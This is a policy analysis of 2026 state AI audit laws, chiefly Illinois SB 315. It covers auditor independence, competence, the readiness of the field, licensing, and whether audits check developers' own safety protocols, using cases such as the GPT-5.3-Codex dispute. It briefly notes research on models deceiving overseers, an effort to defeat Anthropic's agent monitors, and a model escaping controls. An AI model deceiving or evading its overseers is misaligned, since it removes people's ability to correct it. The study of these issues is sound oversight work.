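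For-profit evaluators raise a related problem. Apollo Research, which tests whether AI models deceive the people overseeing them, announced in January 2026 that it was becoming a public benefit corporation, a company that can have shareholders but commits itself to a social mission. If a developer bought shares in such an evaluator, the evaluator could not audit that developer. But if a venture fund owned shares in both, the Illinois rule would probably allow the audit, because neither company would own any of the other.

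The ban applies to the auditor as an organization, while its individual staff need only disclose their conflicts. As worded, it could allow an employee with a large shareholding in the developer to lead the audit. Brundage and colleagues would forbid this for lead auditors but allow other shareholders to take lesser roles, because so many experts own shares that excluding them all might leave too few people. Former employees of a private company may also be unable to sell their shares quickly.

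Kahn (2026), in *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits*, reports that the few people with the right mix of skills often get lucrative offers from the companies they would audit. An auditor who wants a job at the developer has a motive to be lenient, and a salary there may be worth far more than any audit fee.

The Illinois rule does little about auditors who hope to work for the developer later. The report should disclose a job offer as a conflict, but only the auditor knows about a hope of getting one. The usual remedy is a waiting period before an auditor may join a former client. Brundage and colleagues recommend waiting periods both for auditors moving to developers and for developers' employees moving to auditors, but recognize that long ones could exclude too many people in a small field. In that case, they suggest that a developer's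 recent employees work on its audit only as subcontractors with a narrow technical task.

The paper acknowledges that a lead auditor could then act as a front for a subcontractor who does the real work. Illinois requires the lead auditor to sign the report, which at least makes one person accountable for it. The ban on financial interests may not cover subcontractors, because it names only the developer and the third party the developer retains.

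### Competence

When conducting an audit under the Michigan bill, the auditor must employ or contract at least one person with expertise in corporate compliance and at least one with technical expertise in the safety of foundation models, the general-purpose models that the bill covers. Both rewrites of HB 3506 have the same requirement. Neither bill defines expertise, so a developer and its auditor would decide whether, for example, a recent graduate qualifies.

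Pairing compliance expertise with technical expertise makes sense, for example, when a developer has promised to test each new model for its usefulness in making biological weapons. A compliance expert can confirm that a test report exists, that it is dated before the release, and that the right manager approved it. It takes a technical expert to notice that the test was too easy or that the developer ran it on a weaker version of the model.

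The second problem arose in an early outside test of GPT-4. OpenAI acknowledged, in an account quoted in *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, that the testers did not have access to the final version. That version had improvements relevant to the abilities they were testing. Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* explains that AI models are also hard to test because the same input can produce different outputs, so one run proves little, and a system that passed may behave differently after an update.

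Illinois requires an auditor to have "demonstrated competence to perform the audit, including experience employing or contracting" people with technical expertise in frontier model safety. This tests the firm's record and does not literally require such an expert to work on the audit itself, so a firm that hired one for another project last year could qualify. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), by Levi, Ridgway and colleagues at the law firm Skadden, paraphrases the rule as requiring the technical expertise itself, which is more sensible but not quite what the text requires.

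The word "demonstrated" makes the Illinois standard stricter than Michigan's. A newly formed firm could satisfy the Michigan rule on its first day by hiring two people, but in Illinois it would have to show that it could do the job. No audits have yet been done under the Illinois law, so a new entrant will have to rely on related work such as security audits, model evaluations or voluntary reviews of company safety reports.

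No body licenses auditors under any of the three texts. Malackowski and Malackowski note that Illinois also has no registry of AI auditors and no board to discipline them. The developer first judges whether an auditor is competent, and the attorney general could later challenge that judgment in court. SB 315 gives the public some help in assessing competence by requiring the report to list the audit team and describe its methods.

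How much technical skill an auditor needs depends partly on how deep the audit goes. The law firm Cooley expects these audits to involve complex judgments about model safety, deployment decisions and whether safeguards work, unlike familiar financial and privacy audits. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) describes the Illinois audit as "relatively modest" because it checks compliance with the developer's own protocol and does not evaluate the model. A competent accounting firm with a few specialists could manage the audit NYU describes, but very few organizations could manage the kind Cooley expects.

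### Who could do the work by 2028

Accounting firms are the most likely candidates. In a WIRED report, *Illinois Lawmakers Just Passed America's Strongest AI Safety Bill*, Scott Wisor of the Secure AI Project, which supported SB 315, said developers were broadly expected to be able to use the "Big Four": Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC. His forecast does not show that the firms have offered to do the audits.

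These firms already check organizations against written controls, which is close to what the law requires. Malackowski and Malackowski think the firms will have no trouble hiring technical talent, but that fitting it into an auditing method that meets the profession's existing standards will be harder.

Wisor also named METR, AVERI and Transluce as possibilities. All three belong to the AI Evaluator Forum, a coalition of smaller research organizations. None is a ready-made auditor. METR's description of its work includes measurement research, evaluations, incident investigations and published assessments, but not statutory compliance audits. METR has run pilot risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon.

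Some of METR's recent work comes close to auditing, though. According to METR's list of publications, one of its staff spent three weeks in early 2026 trying to defeat some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents. In May, METR published a review of part of an Anthropic risk report. An auditor under the Illinois law would do similar work, but would also have to cover the whole protocol and sign a conclusion about compliance. METR lists 25 technical staff, so regular audits of several developers would take up much of its capacity.

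Apollo Research argues that meaningful testing by outsiders requires "embedded evaluators with employee-equivalent access". These evaluators would see far more than a visiting auditor, but they would also work beside the developer's staff every day and become harder to distinguish from employees over time. An embedded evaluator may therefore be a poor choice to sign an audit, though a good source of evidence for it.

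AVERI has been the clearest about its intentions. Brundage told Kahn that it was a think tank and was not interested in conducting audits. He wrote in his announcement, "We're not trying to be the auditors exactly", although AVERI plans some pilot audits to show that the work is possible. Wisor's suggestion that developers might hire it therefore looks doubtful. AVERI is more likely to help write the standards that other auditors use. When it launched in January 2026, it had raised $7.5 million towards a goal of $13 million to pay for 14 staff over two years.

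Brundage expects existing accounting, auditing and testing firms to move into the field, or start-ups to form. Since no single organization has all the skills, he told Kahn that he imagines "dream teams" of people from an audit firm, a cybersecurity testing firm, an AI safety non-profit and perhaps a university. *Frontier AI Auditing* describes a structure for such teams in which a lead auditor hires specialists as subcontractors and takes responsibility for the whole audit. The Illinois rule fits this structure well because it counts experience contracting with experts as well as employing them.

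A mixed team would also reduce an auditor's dependence on one client's fees. According to Brundage and colleagues, some other fields treat a client as a threat to an auditor's independence once it provides more than 10% or 15% of the firm's yearly fees. If an audit cost $2 million, for illustration, a firm would need more than $13 million in total yearly fees to stay under the 15% limit. That fee would equal roughly 30% of AVERI's planned annual budget of about $6.5 million, but a negligible share of a Big Four firm's income. Brundage and colleagues suggest that AI may need a higher limit because there are so few frontier developers to serve.

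### Is the field too young?

The main objection to SB 315 was that nobody could yet perform the audits it requires. Amy Bos of NetChoice, a technology trade association, testified against the bill before the House Executive Committee on 26 May 2026, the day before the House passed it. In *Illinois SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act Opposition Testimony*, Bos (2026) argued that AI safety auditors had no recognized certification standards, licences, oversight body or agreed method. The bill nevertheless required them to follow "generally accepted auditing standards". She argued that such auditors did not exist and that developers would face penalties of up to $3 million for failing to find them.

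Bos asked legislators either to delete the audit clause or to commission a study and require audits only once the foundations for them existed. When legislators did neither, NetChoice (2026) asked the governor to veto the bill or strike out the clause.

Part of Bos's testimony was mistaken about the bill. She objected that it banned the release of models posing an "unreasonable catastrophic risk" and that an auditor could not judge emotional distress in children, but the law Illinois enacted contains no such ban and no provision on emotional distress in children. The phrase "meaningful human oversight", which she also objected to, is in the law, but as part of the definition of catastrophic risk. An auditor checks what the developer did about such risks under the developer's own protocol.

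Her point about standards is stronger. Brundage and colleagues, who support audits, also write that no set of criteria for auditing frontier AI is universally accepted or sufficiently detailed. When California legislators briefly added an audit requirement to SB 53 in 2025, they set it to start in 2030 for the same reason. Illinois gave the field about nineteen months from Bos's testimony to develop criteria.

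NYU Stern replies that this is enough time, and that the law will itself create expertise and methods. Similarly, according to an August opinion piece in Fortune (2026), METR, Apollo, the biosecurity group SecureBio, security companies and major audit firms already have much of the needed expertise, but there is no system that requires and rewards independent evaluation. No such system existed for most of the field's history. The Frontier Model Forum (2025) described outside assessments as a possible complement to a developer's internal testing "where appropriate", so outsiders had work only when a developer wanted them.

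Malackowski and Malackowski claim that a profession always forms around a new way of measuring things. One of their examples is the laboratory that became UL, which an insurance investigator opened in Chicago in 1894, when electrical fires were common and manufacturers insisted that their products were safe. Another is the profession of independent auditors that federal securities laws created after the crash of 1929. The securities laws support the case for a legal mandate, but UL arose without a statute, from insurers' need to know what they were insuring.

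The two sides are partly talking about different shortages. There seem to be enough people for the first year, because the law covers only a few companies and each needs one audit. The companies most likely to need auditors also seem untroubled, since Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the bill, according to NYU Stern, though NetChoice and two other trade groups opposed it. The companies' support makes the claim that compliance is impossible less convincing.

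But expert time is scarcer than that count of companies suggests. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) describes one evaluator who wanted to test whether a model could exploit serious, unpublished software flaws. To do it responsibly, he would have had to buy details of such flaws at $50,000 to $100,000 each, bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments. Marius Hobbhahn, Apollo's chief executive, told Axios that "External deployment is just no longer the important barrier for harm". Some evaluators want models tested during training, which would give the same small group of experts more work just as the audits begin.

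The shortage of agreed audit methods is more serious, and the delay will fix it only if someone develops those methods in the meantime. The law does not require any state agency to write audit methods or train auditors before 2028. NYU Stern suggests that the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security, which receives the audit reports, could publish non-binding guidance on what counts as an adequate audit.

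The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (2026), whose ten members include the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union, published a best-practice guide for third-party evaluators in July. The guide is for people who test AI systems, but an Illinois auditor will mostly check a company's conduct. Levi and colleagues suggest that developers commission a trial audit before the law requires one. Auditors would probably learn more from a few trials in 2027 than from any guide about which records they need and where the methods fail.

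The law has no exception for a developer that cannot find a qualified auditor. If the field is still not ready in January 2028, developers will probably find firms willing to do the work, whatever its quality. Brundage has warned against auditors "churning out zillions of low-grade audits to meet unrealistic deadlines". A weak first round of audits would formally satisfy the law, and developers could learn from it how little they need to show.

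### Licensing and approval

Licensing auditors would settle in advance who is competent, whereas Illinois leaves the question to the developer and perhaps a court. California has come closest to licensing with SB 813. The version Senator Jerry McNerney introduced in 2025 would have had the attorney general approve private organizations to certify AI developers, and certified developers would have gained a defence in lawsuits over harm. The approval scheme in the final law is voluntary.

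Illinois now requires an audit, and California has a way to approve assessors. A developer could hire a California-approved assessor for its Illinois audit and cite the approval as evidence of "demonstrated competence". Illinois officials would not have to accept it, but the developer would be in a better position than one that had relied on its own judgment in choosing an auditor.

*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes a tiered accreditation programme with extra endorsements for specialties, so an auditor of biological risks, for instance, would need to show expertise in them. It also proposes an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Congress created after the Enron scandal to supervise the auditors of listed companies. The new body would be a non-profit whose standards needed government approval. It would review the quality of audits and could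 withdraw an auditor's accreditation. Brundage argues that a body outside government could pay enough to attract AI experts, which a state agency would struggle to do.

Illinois most obviously lacks the power to withdraw an auditor's accreditation. An auditor that approves a careless developer currently risks its reputation and perhaps a lawsuit, but it can keep auditing, whereas a licensing body could bar it from the work.

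Strict licensing rules would shrink the pool of auditors, which is still small. Developers would also still choose their own auditor, so they could look for the most lenient firm on the approved list. A supervisor that inspected audits could catch some of this, but only after the audits were finished.

Illinois's emergency management agency must report to the legislature and the governor by 1 January 2029 and every year after that. It may recommend changes to the act, giving the state a regular chance to reconsider who may act as auditor. By the first report, it should be clear whom developers hired for the first audits.

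## What the audit measures: the developer's own protocol or the law

An auditor could check whether a developer kept the promises in its own safety protocol, whether it met its duties under the statute, or whether its precautions are good enough for the risks its models pose. Audits under HB 3506 and HB 4668 measure compliance with the protocol and add a few checks on honesty. The Illinois law's audit measures compliance with the statute, which requires the developer to follow its protocol. None of the three requires the auditor to decide whether the models are safe enough.

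*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams et al., 2025) similarly distinguishes a "compliance review", which checks whether a company follows its safety protocol, from an "adequacy review", which examines whether the protocol, and the way the company carries it out, would contain the risks. The audit clauses all call for compliance reviews.

### What each bill makes the auditor check

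Illinois's HB 3506, as first published, requires the auditor to report whether the developer has followed its own protocol, including "any instances of noncompliance or ambiguous compliance". The auditor must also list passages of the protocol that are too unclear to tell whether the developer has complied, and report where it believes the developer may have knowingly made false or misleading statements in its safety documents or redacted them improperly. Michigan's HB 4668 has the same requirements but leaves out ambiguous compliance.

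These lists omit several duties that the same bills impose. Both bills would require a risk report at least every 90 days, and five years of test records detailed enough for qualified outsiders to repeat the tests. If a developer skipped a quarterly report, the auditor would not have to mention it unless the developer had committed to one in its protocol.

The Illinois law requires a broader audit, an "independent audit of compliance with the requirements of this Section", meaning Section 10 of the act. According to the Illinois General Assembly's enrolled text, that section requires developers to write, publish and follow a protocol, review it every year, publish a transparency report for each new model, and regularly summarize risks from internal use. It also bans false statements and sets rules on redaction. Because the section contains the audit rules too, from the second year an auditor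 could check whether the developer published the previous audit report on time.

The auditor does not have to check duties in other sections, such as the 72-hour deadline for reporting safety incidents, the whistleblower protections and the yearly disclosure statement. But the protocol must describe how the developer identifies and responds to safety incidents. If the developer promises in the protocol to report incidents within 72 hours, the audit covers that deadline too.

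Whether an audit measures compliance with the law or with the developer's own protocol would matter in a case like one from 2026. According to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #77*, the Midas Project, a watchdog group that tracks AI companies' safety commitments, accused SpaceXAI of a possible breach of California law because the company had not published transparency reporting. An auditor under the Illinois law would have to look into such a failure, because the statute requires the report. Under HB 3506 or HB 4668, the failure would probably not be on the list of things the auditor checks.

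| Must the auditor assess this? | HB 3506 | HB 4668 | SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the developer followed its own protocol | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Whether the protocol covers the subjects the law lists | No | No | Yes |
| Whether the developer published the other reports the law requires | No | No | Yes |
| Whether it made false or misleading statements | Yes, about documents the bill requires | Yes, about documents the bill requires | Yes, about catastrophic risk generally |
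| Whether its redactions were proper | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Which passages of the protocol are too unclear to check | Yes | Yes | No |
| Whether it reported safety incidents on time | No | No | No |
| Whether its models are safe enough | No | No | No |

Two parts of the Illinois law come close to making the auditor judge safety, but neither does. The protocol must describe how the developer reviews the "adequacy of mitigations" when it decides whether to deploy a model or use it extensively inside the company. The auditor can check that this review took place, but does not have to say whether its conclusion was right. The auditor must also assess the developer's internal controls in detail, but these controls are for making sure staff carry out the protocol, so a company could have excellent controls and a weak protocol.

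### A late test and a vague promise

Suppose a developer promises in its protocol to test every new model, before release, for its usefulness in making biological weapons. It also promises to apply "adequate" safeguards to any model that does well on the test, but the protocol does not define "adequate". The developer releases a model on 1 March and runs the test on 22 March. The model does well, so the developer adds a filter that blocks some questions about biology.

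An auditor under HB 3506 would have to report the late test as noncompliance. The bill covers "any" instance, so the late test counts even if nobody misused the model during those three weeks. The filter is harder to assess because the auditor cannot tell whether it is adequate in the developer's sense. The auditor would have to list the word "adequate" as unclear, and would probably also record the filter as ambiguous compliance.

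An auditor under HB 4668 would report the same late test and the same unclear word. The auditor would not need to list ambiguous compliance separately, so the report might include less about what the developer did with the filter. Under either bill, if the developer stated in its next quarterly report that the test came before the release, the auditor would also have to report a possible false statement.

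An auditor under the Illinois law would treat the late test as a breach of the duty to comply with the protocol. The auditor must describe the breach if it is a "material deviation", which leaves more room for judgment than "any instances". This breach would be hard to dismiss as minor because the public could use an untested model for three weeks. The report would then have to explain the deviation and the reasons for it, and include any recommendations for improvement.

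The late test might also breach the developer's duty to summarize the risk assessments it has conducted, and their results, in each new model's transparency report, because a report published on 1 March could not include results from 22 March. The developer could answer that it had to summarize only the assessments it had done by then, and the wording of the duty gives that answer some support. An auditor might still find a problem if the report led readers to think the testing was complete.

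The vague promise to apply "adequate" safeguards would probably get less attention in Illinois. The auditor has to decide whether the developer substantially complied with that promise, and almost any filter is adequate under some definition. The auditor does not have to point out that the promise has no clear meaning. It could object that the protocol fails to describe how the developer approaches "applying mitigations", one of the ten subjects the law lists, but a developer that had added a sentence or two about filters could reasonably claim that it had described this.

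The Illinois auditor might find more fault with the late test, while the auditor under the older bills would have to point out that the promise is vague. Neither would report whether the filter could stop someone from getting help with a weapon.

### Why developers might promise less

The main objection to auditing developers against their own protocols is that it rewards weak protocols. In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, an essay for the Midas Project, Gallagher writes that auditing alone fails "if the standards being audited against are hollow".

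According to this argument, developers write the standard and can rewrite it whenever they like, while the law punishes them for breaking it but not for setting it low. A careful company lawyer would therefore advise promising less, or using wording too vague for anyone to prove a breach. Outside audits strengthen this incentive because they make a broken promise more likely to be discovered.

Developers write the standard under all three texts, since none sets a threshold or names a test. Illinois's SB 315 sets a civil penalty for a large developer that fails to comply with its own protocol, but none for a protocol that is merely unambitious.

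HB 3506, as introduced, would have required courts hearing claims that a developer failed to take reasonable care to consider both the quality of the developer's protocol and how closely the developer had followed it. This would have partly offset the advantage of a thin protocol, which might have made the audit easier but hurt the developer in court. SB 315 has no such provision, though it does not stop a court from considering the same facts under ordinary negligence law.

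Under SB 315, a developer can also rewrite its own protocol. It must publish and justify a material change, but it does not need anyone's approval, and the law does not bar changes that weaken the protocol.

The best evidence on whether companies will respond this way is how they responded to California's SB 53. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025) reports that Anthropic set out its compliance plan on 19 December 2025, less than two weeks before the law took effect. Anthropic had followed its Responsible Scaling Policy since 2023, but it published a new document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, to satisfy the law. Anthropic said the older policy would "remain our voluntary safety policy", even where it went beyond the legal requirements.

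Gallagher calls the new document "significantly thinner" and writes that it defines levels of risk without attaching binding safeguards to them. She expects that an auditor would probably find that Anthropic had followed it, because Anthropic designed it to be easy to comply with. In February 2026 Anthropic also dropped its commitment to pause development if it could not meet its safety thresholds. That commitment was in the voluntary policy, so dropping it did not directly change Anthropic's obligations under California law.

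OpenAI did something similar on 28 May 2026. Its older Preparedness Framework remains "the foundation" of its approach, according to OpenAI (2026), while a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, addresses specific legal duties. The second document is the company's official protocol under California law and also covers the European Union's code of practice. OpenAI designed it to meet the baseline requirements of "various frontier AI laws", so the company would probably use it, or a successor, in Illinois too.

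The two OpenAI documents treat dangerous hacking ability differently. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has a "High" level for models that remove existing bottlenecks to large-scale cyber operations, and lists the safeguards such models require. The governance framework describes its second level of cyber risk in nearly the same words but requires no particular safeguard. OpenAI commits to "appropriate" mitigations, tailored to each model "as appropriate", and "may solicit" advice from outside experts.

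An auditor could still check some promises in OpenAI's governance framework. The company promises to assess the framework at least every 12 months, to document why it considers a model's risks acceptable, and not to deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels. But OpenAI decides what level of risk is acceptable, so the last promise depends on the company's own judgment.

These cases fit the objection well, but they do not prove that audits cause weak protocols. California does not require an audit, so the companies were responding to legal liability in general. Much of the vagueness also predates the laws. Homewood and colleagues point out that OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from 2023, called its own risk thresholds "speculative". Anthropic's voluntary policy already contained a line about what the company "may" ask outside experts. Some of this wording probably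 reflects real uncertainty about how to measure the risks.

A separate voluntary policy may also have legitimate uses. It lets a company test ambitious ideas without risking a fine each time one proves impractical, but the auditor will probably measure the company against the more cautious document.

A developer can also keep a strong promise but avoid triggering it by finding that its systems lack the relevant capabilities. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's policy, said the company's old commitments created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". Gallagher, who quotes him, adds that he does not believe Anthropic made unreasonable decisions under that pressure. An auditor can check that a developer ran the promised tests and that the right committee discussed them. It is much harder for the auditor to say that the committee was wrong,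 and a bill that asks auditors to measure compliance gives them little reason to try.

It is easier to catch a company breaking a specific promise. According to Gallagher, xAI published a protocol in August 2025 under which it would not deploy a model that lied more than 50% of the time on MASK, a test of honesty. A week later it released a coding model that lied 71.9% of the time, and argued that the threshold did not apply to models designed for coding. Critics could see the conflict because the promise included a number. A company's lawyers might well advise leaving numbers out of its protocol for that reason.

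### Minimum contents and publication

The laws require protocols to cover certain subjects, so a developer cannot omit one altogether. For example, a developer with an incentive to weaken its protocol could not delete its policy on stolen models, because SB 315 requires it to describe how it secures unreleased models against theft. HB 4668 and HB 3506 go further by requiring the protocol to describe each subject "in detail".

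The two older bills would also have covered arguments like xAI's, because both require a protocol to explain how the developer excludes models it considers low-risk. A company that wanted to exempt its coding models would have had to write that exemption into its protocol beforehand. The Illinois list does not include this requirement.

Requiring a protocol to cover certain subjects does not make it ambitious, though. A developer could satisfy all of these texts by promising one short biological test a year and describing it in great detail. The Illinois auditor can at least find that a required subject is missing, a check the older bills do not assign to the auditor. But the Illinois law, SB 315, requires only that the protocol "describes how" the developer approaches each subject, while the older bills are stricter and require this "in detail".

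Publication lets competitors, journalists and groups such as the Midas Project see weak promises. This probably has some effect, since a company that cuts a well-known commitment must publish its reasons. Yet Anthropic and OpenAI both published their legal documents, and each could still point to a more ambitious voluntary policy. A company may get most of the reputational benefit from its voluntary policy and most of the legal protection from its legal document.

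The ban on false statements in SB 315 limits this tactic. A developer may not make a materially false or misleading statement about "its management of catastrophic risk", and the ban also covers statements outside the documents that the law requires. A company could therefore break the law if its voluntary policy described a safeguard as current practice after the company had stopped using it. The ban is in Section 10, which the audit covers, so an Illinois auditor would have a reason to read the voluntary policy as well.

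The ban exempts statements a developer made in good faith that were reasonable at the time, and a company could argue that a promise about future models states an intention rather than a fact. The equivalent bans in HB 3506 and HB 4668 concern only documents produced under those bills, so they would probably not cover a separate voluntary policy.

### The duty to report unclear passages

Vague wording in a protocol normally benefits the developer because an auditor cannot show a breach. HB 3506 and HB 4668 would address this problem most directly, by requiring the auditor to identify unclear passages and the developer to publish the auditor's report within 90 days of its completion.

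Neither bill penalizes an unclear passage in itself. But a developer must have a protocol that describes the required subjects in detail, and the attorney general could sue if it does not. A published list of passages that an auditor could not apply would be useful evidence in such a case. A developer that received the same finding two years in a row would struggle to claim it had not noticed the problem.

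The clause works less well against promises that are clear but optional. If a protocol says the company "may" consult outside experts, the company complies whether or not it does. An auditor can easily determine compliance, so the passage does not seem to belong on the list. The same is true of a clear promise to do very little. The clause therefore discourages vague wording but leaves a developer free to promise less.

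The Illinois law does not keep this duty. It lists seven required items for the audit report, and none concerns unclear wording. The report must include any advice the auditor has on improving the developer's compliance, but this item applies where the auditor has found a material deviation. An auditor that could not find a deviation because the developer's promise was too vague would have no clear duty to say so.

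An Illinois auditor may still choose to report vague wording. The law's reference to generally accepted auditing standards may encourage this, since accountants are normally supposed to check that their criteria are specific enough to measure against. A developer could reply that the legislature listed the contents of the report and left this out. The omission looks like a loss, especially since the same House sponsor handled both bills.

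### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

A February 2026 dispute over one of OpenAI's coding models shows how much can depend on one unclear passage. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the model's safety report, describes it as the first model the company treated as High in cybersecurity. OpenAI had no definitive proof that the model had reached that level, but took a cautious approach because it could not rule this out.

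The Preparedness Framework's entry for High cybersecurity has separate columns for the risk and the safeguards. The safeguards column requires protections against misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developer did not intend) before "large-scale internal deployment" and sets no further condition. According to the risk column, a model could escape OpenAI's controls if it had strong hacking skills "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy. Long-range autonomy is the ability to carry out a long series of actions, enough to cause a severe harm such as a cyberattack, without human direction.

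*OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework, and so possibly SB 53. The group said OpenAI appeared to have deployed GPT-5.3-Codex without first putting the misalignment safeguards in place. OpenAI answered that it was "confident in our compliance with frontier safety laws, including SB 53". It said the framework required the safeguards only for a model with both High cyber capability and long-range autonomy, and that GPT-5.3-Codex had not demonstrated that autonomy.

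OpenAI had already written in the system card that it had "recently realized" that the existing wording was ambiguous and could suggest that any model rated High in cybersecurity needed the safeguards. It promised to clarify its intended meaning in future versions. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI policy group, wrote on X that after reading the documents he did not find the wording ambiguous. The Midas Project also argued that OpenAI should have clarified any unclear rules before the release.

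OpenAI's reading has some support. The only reason the risk column gives for guarding against misalignment involves a model with both abilities. The safeguards column is also headed "guidelines", although its entries begin with the word "Require". AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an outside reading from April 2025, before the dispute, says that High cyber capability "probably" triggers misalignment safeguards for large-scale internal deployment.

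The critics' reading nevertheless fits the document better. Elsewhere in the framework, OpenAI lists arguments that a company can use to show that its safeguards against a misaligned model are sufficient, including that the model cannot act autonomously. Under that approach, OpenAI could have relied on the model's lack of autonomy, but it would have argued this in a formal report on its safeguards rather than using it as a reason to skip the requirement.

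Under the framework's separate entry on long-range autonomy, OpenAI should require a misalignment safeguards report if a model has High capabilities in any tracked area. The entry's placement under autonomy fits OpenAI's reading, but its wording can support the other side because it makes High capability the only condition.

OpenAI's defence also depends on a claim that is difficult to check, because the company acknowledged that it had no robust way to measure long-range autonomy and had relied on substitutes, such as a benchmark of tasks in a computer terminal. The system card contains evidence on both sides. OpenAI wrote that its simulated hacking exercises suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy", and US government testers saw the model make progress after tens of hours of work. But the model solved none of the multi-stage hacking scenarios that the security company Irregular gave it.

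The system card also shows that OpenAI had some protection in place. It had been monitoring its internally deployed models for five months, but only after the fact, and it acknowledged that this monitoring would not be adequate for a formal report on the risks of internal deployment. If the critics are right about the wording, that acknowledgment makes it difficult to argue that OpenAI met the requirement in substance.

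An auditor under HB 3506 would almost certainly have had to report the passage as unclear, since OpenAI itself had called it ambiguous. The auditor could also have recorded the release as ambiguous compliance, or as noncompliance if it accepted the critics' reading. HB 4668 would also have required the auditor to report the unclear passage. Readers of either report would have learned that the company's compliance depended on a disputed interpretation.

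Under the Illinois law, the auditor would have had to choose an interpretation. It could agree with OpenAI, find no deviation and leave the issue out of its conclusions, or agree with the critics and probably have to describe a material deviation. The act has no rule on whose reading prevails when a protocol is ambiguous. An auditor that wanted to keep its client would have a reason to accept the client's explanation.

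OpenAI's disclosure would probably protect it from a charge of making a misleading statement. It published its interpretation with the model, and Illinois's ban on misleading statements exempts reasonable ones made in good faith. The disclosure would not settle whether OpenAI had followed its protocol, because a company's later explanation of a promise may differ from what the promise meant when it was made.

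It is unclear whether California's attorney general pursued the allegation, because his office told Nolan that it could not confirm or deny any investigation. OpenAI's later governance framework, which it uses for legal compliance, omits the disputed requirement, so a similar release today might raise no question under that framework. In August 2026, eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reported that OpenAI was also rewriting the Preparedness Framework.

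### How a reviewer could check an unclear protocol

Homewood and colleagues suggest practical ways to assess vague promises. The 14 co-authors, who include staff from the Centre for the Governance of AI, SaferAI and METR, wrote mainly about reviews that companies commission voluntarily. The simplest method is to grade the company on each promise as written, for example as compliant, partially compliant or noncompliant. This is cheap and easy for outsiders to follow, but the grade depends heavily on the reviewer's interpretation when a promise is vague.

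A more thorough method turns each promise into controls, specific steps a reviewer can confirm with a yes or a no. Homewood and colleagues give the example of keeping a safety case (a structured argument that a model is safe enough to use) accurate after the model's release. Their controls include naming two staff members to monitor the safety case, reviewing possible threats every quarter and holding a meeting after each release. The reviewer tests a random selection of controls and notes any deviations and uncertainty.

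The invented developer might turn its promise of "adequate" safeguards into three controls: a named team must attack the filter before release, the filter must block an agreed share of dangerous requests, and a senior manager must approve the results. The auditor could then check each control. The auditor still would not know whether the agreed share was high enough, but the company could no longer decide after the fact that whatever filter it had used was adequate.

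The method might have helped OpenAI even more. To write a control for High cyber capability, someone would have had to decide whether the yes-or-no question "Did the model have misalignment safeguards before large-scale internal use?" applied to all models with that capability or only to those with long-range autonomy. OpenAI would have discovered the ambiguity while drafting the control, perhaps months before it had a model waiting for release.

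Homewood and colleagues also describe a maturity model, which grades from 1 to 5 how well a company carries out a process. A company at level 1 might make few or no forecasts of when its models will become dangerous, while one at level 3, a common target, makes them consistently and uses them in decisions. Maturity grades suit a promise to keep improving, but they would be a poor way to check whether a company ran a test before a release date.

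Both detailed methods cost more, and controls can become too rigid as risks change. The methods also leave the basic problem partly unsolved, because the company, or a firm it pays, would write the controls before the review, and a developer that wanted an easy audit could write controls that are easy to meet. Homewood and colleagues propose two remedies for vague promises. Reviewers could state when they cannot determine compliance, and companies could require reviewers to highlight promises that need more precise wording. The second remedy would give a voluntary review much the same finding on clarity that HB 3506 and HB 4668 would have required. An Illinois developer could write it into its auditor's contract.

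Gallagher would go further and have someone other than the developers set the standard. She compares AI protocols with accounting rules, which the Financial Accounting Standards Board, an expert non-profit, writes under the oversight of a federal regulator. She also cites a proposal by Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark for government to set the outcomes it wants and license competing private bodies to work out the methods. The policy writer Dean Ball, by contrast, has argued that SB 53's lack of prescriptive rules may be a strength because the technology is changing too fast for policymakers to define the best standards. This is a good reason to keep technical thresholds out of a statute, but a weaker objection to an expert body that can revise its rules every few months.

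The Illinois law leaves a little room for outside standards. If a developer committed to a named standard in its protocol's section on outside standards, the auditor would have to check that the developer followed it, and the audit would then use some criteria the developer hadn't written. OpenAI's governance framework goes some way towards this on information security. It describes the company's security programme as aligned with four named standards from ISO, an international standards body, and lists certification to one of them, ISO 27001, which an auditor could confirm. On the wider risks of frontier AI, OpenAI describes its approach as "informed by" emerging standards, which is much harder to check.

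## What the auditor must conclude and sign

After comparing the developer's conduct with the statute and the protocol, an Illinois auditor must write a report with seven required parts, and the lead auditor must sign it. The two older bills also require a report, but neither requires a signature or an account of how the auditor did the work.

### What the report must contain

The most important item on the Illinois General Assembly's list is a description of whether the developer has "substantially complied" with Section 10 of the act, which the audit covers. If there are material deviations, the auditor must describe them, explain any deviation "and its rationale", and include any recommendations for better policies and processes. The act does not specify whose rationale this is, but it is probably the developer's, so a report on a late safety test would include the company's account of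 why it released the model anyway.

The report must also assess the developer's internal controls in detail. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) notes that the act does not define "internal controls". The auditor must cover the "empowerment of senior personnel responsible for such implementation", but nothing earlier in that item mentions implementation. DLA Piper takes "such implementation" to mean implementation of the protocol. The drafters probably adapted the item from California's vetoed *SB 1047*, which has a nearly identical passage about personnel responsible for "ensuring compliance".

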